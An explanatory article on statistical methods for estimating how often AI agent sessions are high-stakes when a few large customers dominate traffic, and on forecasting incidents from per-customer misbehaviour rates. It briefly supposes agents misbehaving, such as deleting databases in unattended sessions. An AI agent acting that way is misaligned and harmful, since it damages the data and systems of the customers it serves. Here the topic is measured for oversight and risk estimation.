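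The sources disagree about the remedy. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends routinely using a refined bootstrap, the wild cluster bootstrap. But Chiang and colleagues prove that both this method and the simple cluster bootstrap fail when the exponent is below 2, and they propose two alternatives.

The first method is subsampling. The analyst draws many small subsets of customers and calculates an estimate and a standard error from each. For each subset, the analyst subtracts the full sample's estimate from the subset's estimate and divides by the subset's standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results replace the usual −1.96 and 1.96. Subsampling keeps the original estimate and doesn't require knowing the exponent. But it works only if the exponent is above 1, and the counts of Anthropic's large customers implied exponents below 1.

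The second alternative gives every customer the same weight, regardless of size. This works even with an exponent of 1, but it estimates the high-stakes share of the average customer's sessions instead of the high-stakes share of all sessions.

Clustering standard errors works much better when nearly all the clusters are small. In its study of expertise, Anthropic clustered its regression's standard errors by user, and users averaged only 1.7 sessions each.

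### Examining every large customer

National statistics offices have a similar problem, because a few huge firms can dominate a country's output. Statistics Canada's *Sampling* guidelines recommend that samples of highly skewed populations always include the largest units, which survey statisticians call a take-all stratum. *The Sample Design of the Quarterly Survey of Financial Statements* (Bohossian, Daoust and Gauthier, 2009) describes a Canadian survey that covers all of the largest enterprises and a sample of the medium-sized ones.

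An analyst of agent traffic could do the same in four steps:

1. List the customers by traffic share and choose a cutoff.
2. Label all sessions, or a random sample of them, from every customer above the cutoff.
3. Draw a random sample of the remaining customers and label their sessions.
4. Calculate the frequency for each group and weight it by the group's share of traffic.

At the example provider, the analyst could include all five large customers and a sample of 195 small ones. High-stakes sessions make up 2% of the large customers' traffic and, in a typical sample, 0.4% of the small customers' traffic. Weighting each group by its share of total traffic gives an estimate of 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.4% = 0.8%.

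Including a customer with certainty doesn't mean reading all of its sessions. If the analyst labels 1,000 random sessions from each large customer, the design compares with the alternatives as follows:

| Method | Sessions labelled | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 customers at random | about 40,000 on average | 1.2 points |
| All 5 large customers and 195 small ones | 34,250 | 0.11 points |
| Random sessions from the complete log | 34,250 | 0.05 points |

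Always including the large customers cuts the typical error (root-mean-square error) to about a tenth of that in the plain sample of customers, with fewer sessions to label.

The last row shows that a take-all stratum is unnecessary if the analyst can draw individual sessions from a complete log. It is more useful when the analyst has to collect data from each customer separately. For example, to learn whether people review agents' output outside the provider's view, the analyst has to ask the customers. Asking the five large companies and a sample of the small ones is more practical than asking all 5,005.

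If the analyst examines every customer with at least 0.1% of traffic, each remaining customer can contribute less than 0.1 percentage points to p. At most 1,000 customers can have shares that large, because shares can't add up to more than 100%. In concentrated traffic there are usually far fewer, and the example provider has five.

Some business surveys skip the smallest firms because they add little to totals such as sales. Skipping the smallest customers is riskier when estimating the frequency of a rare label. If the skipped customers account for 2% of all traffic, they could contribute as much as 2 percentage points to p, which is more than twice the true frequency in the example.

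The method also depends on an accurate and current list of customers. If k had recently grown from a small customer into a large one, but the analyst's list still classed it as small, the sample would again miss it about 96% of the time. *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) describes how the agency deals with this problem by updating its business register from tax and payroll records and giving priority to classifying the largest and most complex businesses correctly. All businesses within one enterprise share the first nine digits of their tax number, which makes them easier to link. An AI provider has no such number for accounts that one company opened separately.

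The largest customers don't always have the most high-stakes sessions, so a provider with rough labels could rank customers by apparent high-stakes sessions as well as by size, and examine everyone near the top of either list.

A take-all stratum removes only sampling error, so it doesn't protect a forecast against large customers who leave or change their settings.

### Capping each customer's contribution

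Another option is to limit how many sessions from each customer can count. With a cap of 1,000, the analyst keeps 1,000 random sessions from each large customer and all the sessions from everyone else. For the example provider, the results depend on the cap:

| Cap per customer | Estimate | Jackknife standard error | Customer k's part of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 0.49 points | 62.5% |
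| 10,000 sessions | 0.50% | 0.12 points | 25% |
| 1,000 sessions | 0.41% | 0.03 points | 3% |
| Every customer counts equally | 0.40% | 0.03 points | 0.5% |

A cap of 1,000 sessions per customer makes the standard error about 16 times smaller, but it also halves the estimate. The capped estimate measures a different quantity, the frequency in traffic where no customer has more than 1,000 sessions. Chiang and colleagues warn about this bias, which can arise when large clusters differ from small ones. A cap could also raise the estimate, for example if the largest customer only ran automated checks that servers were working.

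An analyst who chose the cap after seeing the labels could report almost any figure between 0.40% and 0.80%, so analysts have to set the cap in advance. They also have to apply it to the right unit, which may not be the account. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic averaged about 700 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have removed little of that traffic unless some accounts were much busier than average.

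Capping has a more basic problem when the concern is accidents, because it treats heavy users as noise when they are part of the risk. Customer k's agents run 5,000 high-stakes sessions a month, most of the provider's total, and any of those sessions could delete a database. If agents misbehave in 2% of high-stakes sessions, the provider should expect 160 incidents a month. Applying the same rate to the capped frequency of 0.41% of a million sessions gives only 82.

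Reporting both the capped and uncapped figures is better than reporting only the capped one, because they answer different questions. The uncapped figure is the right one for the expected number of incidents at this provider last month. The capped figure is often a better guide to ordinary customers' habits, and perhaps to use at another provider that has no very heavy user.

A large gap between the two figures, such as a p of 0.80% without a cap and 0.41% with one, also shows that large customers use agents quite differently from the rest. A small gap is weaker evidence that they use agents similarly, because large customers can offset each other. If one runs many high-stakes sessions and another runs none, the capped and uncapped figures could be nearly equal, and the gap would widen if either customer left.

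### Minimum-customer rules

Providers also remove data to protect privacy, which can remove the concentrated use an analyst is looking for. For example, Anthropic's published map of agent tasks plots the average risk and autonomy of groups of similar tool calls, but it omits groups below a minimum number of customers or distinct tool calls.

Suppose a group of calls is included only if it comes from at least ten customers. The rule would remove 20,000 calls from three companies to agents that manage power stations, but keep 500 calls from twelve companies to agents that book restaurants. This affects the map of agent use more than a random loss of data would. Anthropic described the part of its map with both high risk and high autonomy as sparsely populated but not empty. New and risky uses probably start with a few customers, so the rule may be one reason that part looked so sparse.

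The overall share of irreversible calls, 0.8%, may not have this problem. Anthropic describes the exclusion as applying to groups, so calls from excluded groups may still count towards the overall shares. If they do, the 0.8% would be right, but readers couldn't see what some of the most concentrated high-stakes agents were doing.

If a published frequency leaves out some groups, readers need to know how much traffic is missing. If 6% of sessions are missing and 0.5% of the rest are high-stakes, the overall frequency could be anywhere from 0.47% to 6.47%.

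These rules will probably become stricter. According to Anthropic's August 2026 appendix, privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. They couldn't identify any users, but Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. Staff also review the groups by hand. For METR's study of Claude Code, they redacted or removed 1.8% of the groups, which contained 2.96% of the conversations. If an estimate of p is below 1%, a gap of that size can matter more than the sampling error.

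A provider could merge all the groups that fall below the minimum and publish their combined traffic and share of high-stakes sessions. Publishing the small groups separately could link an identifiable organisation to its non-public activity, which Anthropic counts as a harm. If the merged group came from 400 customers, readers would see how risky the hidden uses are without learning what any one company does. This would work less well if one company made most of the calls, because competitors might guess which company it was.

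Withholding a number can also fail to hide it, because readers may be able to calculate it from the published ones. In the appendix's example, 70% of 100 conversations have low frustration and 29% have medium frustration, so the remaining one must have high frustration. Similarly, a provider that publishes the share of sessions that are not high-stakes also reveals p, the share that are.

### What to report with an estimate

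MacKinnon and colleagues recommend checking two properties of every cluster, leverage and influence. Leverage is how much the cluster could change the results, and influence is how much the estimate changes when the analyst leaves the cluster out. For a simple frequency, a customer's leverage is its traffic share. All five large customers in the example have the same leverage, about 250 times the average, but only customer k has much influence. Leaving k out lowers the estimate from 0.80% to 0.32%, while leaving out any of the other four raises it to 0.84%.

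They also describe an effective number of clusters, which accounts for differences in size. For a simple frequency, it equals 1/H if sessions from the same customer are unrelated (ρ = 0), which gives 79 for the example provider. It is about 5 if each customer's sessions are all alike (ρ = 1), and also if ρ is only 0.1. In both of these cases, the estimate is about as fragile as one based on five customers, which readers would probably not expect if told that it covers 5,005.

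A published estimate could include all of this in a short table. For the example provider:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Period and traffic covered | January, all customers |
| How sessions are grouped | By the organisation that sets permissions |
| Sessions | 1,000,000, of which 8,000 are high-stakes |
| Customers with high-stakes sessions | 201, of which the largest has 62.5% of these sessions |
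| Largest traffic shares | Five customers with 5% each |
| Frequency with each large customer left out | 0.32% to 0.84% |
| Frequency with a cap of 1,000 sessions per customer | 0.41% |
| Traffic missing because of privacy rules | None |
| Target population | This provider's January traffic, not later months or other providers |

The range from 0.32% to 0.84% shows what the estimate could have been if one existing customer had been absent. It isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't measure how likely such an absence is. It also doesn't account for customers who haven't arrived yet. An analyst who expects new large customers can use the departure formula in reverse to add a hypothetical one, such as a customer with 5% of traffic and a high-stakes share of 10%.

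Leaving out one customer at a time can also miss concentration spread across several customers. Suppose ten customers each have 1% of traffic, 8% of their sessions are high-stakes, and nobody else has any high-stakes sessions. The frequency is again 0.8%, and leaving out any one of the ten only lowers it to 0.73%, which makes the estimate look stable. But if all ten use the same coding product, one new default setting could affect them all at once. The table should therefore also include the number of customers behind the positive cases.

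The main obstacle to such a table is confidentiality. If a reader knows that a customer has 5% of traffic and that leaving it out lowers p from 0.80% to 0.32%, they can calculate that about 10% of that customer's sessions are high-stakes. In the example, five customers have the same traffic share, so the reader wouldn't know which one it was. If one customer were clearly larger than the rest, the provider could round the figures or give the exact ones only to an outside auditor.

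Anthropic's post on agent autonomy states the period, the sample size and several limitations of the data. It doesn't report how many customers made the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible, or what share of those calls came from the largest of them. Those two numbers would help readers judge the 0.8% figure more than added precision would.

### Summing risk customer by customer

The formula for expected incidents, N × p × m, uses one misbehaviour rate m for everyone. If customers' agents misbehave at different rates, the sum has to go customer by customer:

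expected incidents = N × Σ w_i p_i m_i

where m_i is the misbehaviour rate in customer i's high-stakes sessions. Multiplying the average frequency by the average misbehaviour rate gives the same answer only if the two are unrelated across customers.

Suppose a developer measures m with a set of test scenarios that resembles its overall traffic, so 5% of the scenarios come from work like k's and 95% from everyone else's. For the example provider, three possible cases are:

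| k's misbehaviour rate | Everyone else's | Average in the tests | Incidents from N × p × average | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 3.83% | 306 | 145 |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 160 | 160 |
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.68% | 54 | 215 |

In the first row, k's agents are unusually reliable, and the simple product overstates the number of incidents by a factor of two. In the last row, it understates the number by a factor of four. Every measurement in the table is correct, and so is p. The error arises because k supplies only 5% of the test scenarios but 62.5% of the high-stakes sessions.

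The difference between the two calculations is the covariance between frequency and misbehaviour, weighted by traffic:

Σ w_i p_i m_i = p × m̄ + Σ w_i (p_i − p)(m_i − m̄)

where m̄ is the traffic-weighted average misbehaviour rate. The last term is positive if customers with more high-stakes sessions also have agents that misbehave more, and negative if their agents misbehave less.

Companies that let agents run unattended could be more careful than others or less careful. They may have tested the agents thoroughly first. Anthropic found that sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise in the task reached verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. If expert users also give agents more freedom, the people running the most independent agents may be fairly capable. But success isn't the same as good behaviour, and a company that gives an agent unrestricted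 access to save time may also be careless about its instructions.

An analyst can still use a single rate by weighting each customer's m_i by its high-stakes sessions instead of its traffic. In the first row of the table, this gives 145/8,000, or 1.8%, and multiplying by N and p gives the correct 145. But calculating that rate requires the same information about customers as the full sum.

An analyst cannot measure m_i separately for thousands of small customers. Each of the 200 small customers with high-stakes sessions has only 15 such sessions a month, so even a misbehaviour rate of 4% would produce less than one incident a month on average. The analyst can instead divide customers as in a take-all design, estimating a separate rate for each large customer and a pooled rate for the small ones.

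The same division shows where testing is most useful. A developer could recreate k's system prompt, tools and permissions and run the agent 500 times. If the runs were independent and the agent never misbehaved, the upper bound on k's misbehaviour rate would be about 0.6% by the rule of three, or 30 incidents a month. If the 500 runs instead used scenarios that resemble overall traffic, only about 25 would be like k's. If the agent misbehaved in none of those 25, the upper bound for k would be about 11%, or more than 500 incidents a month.
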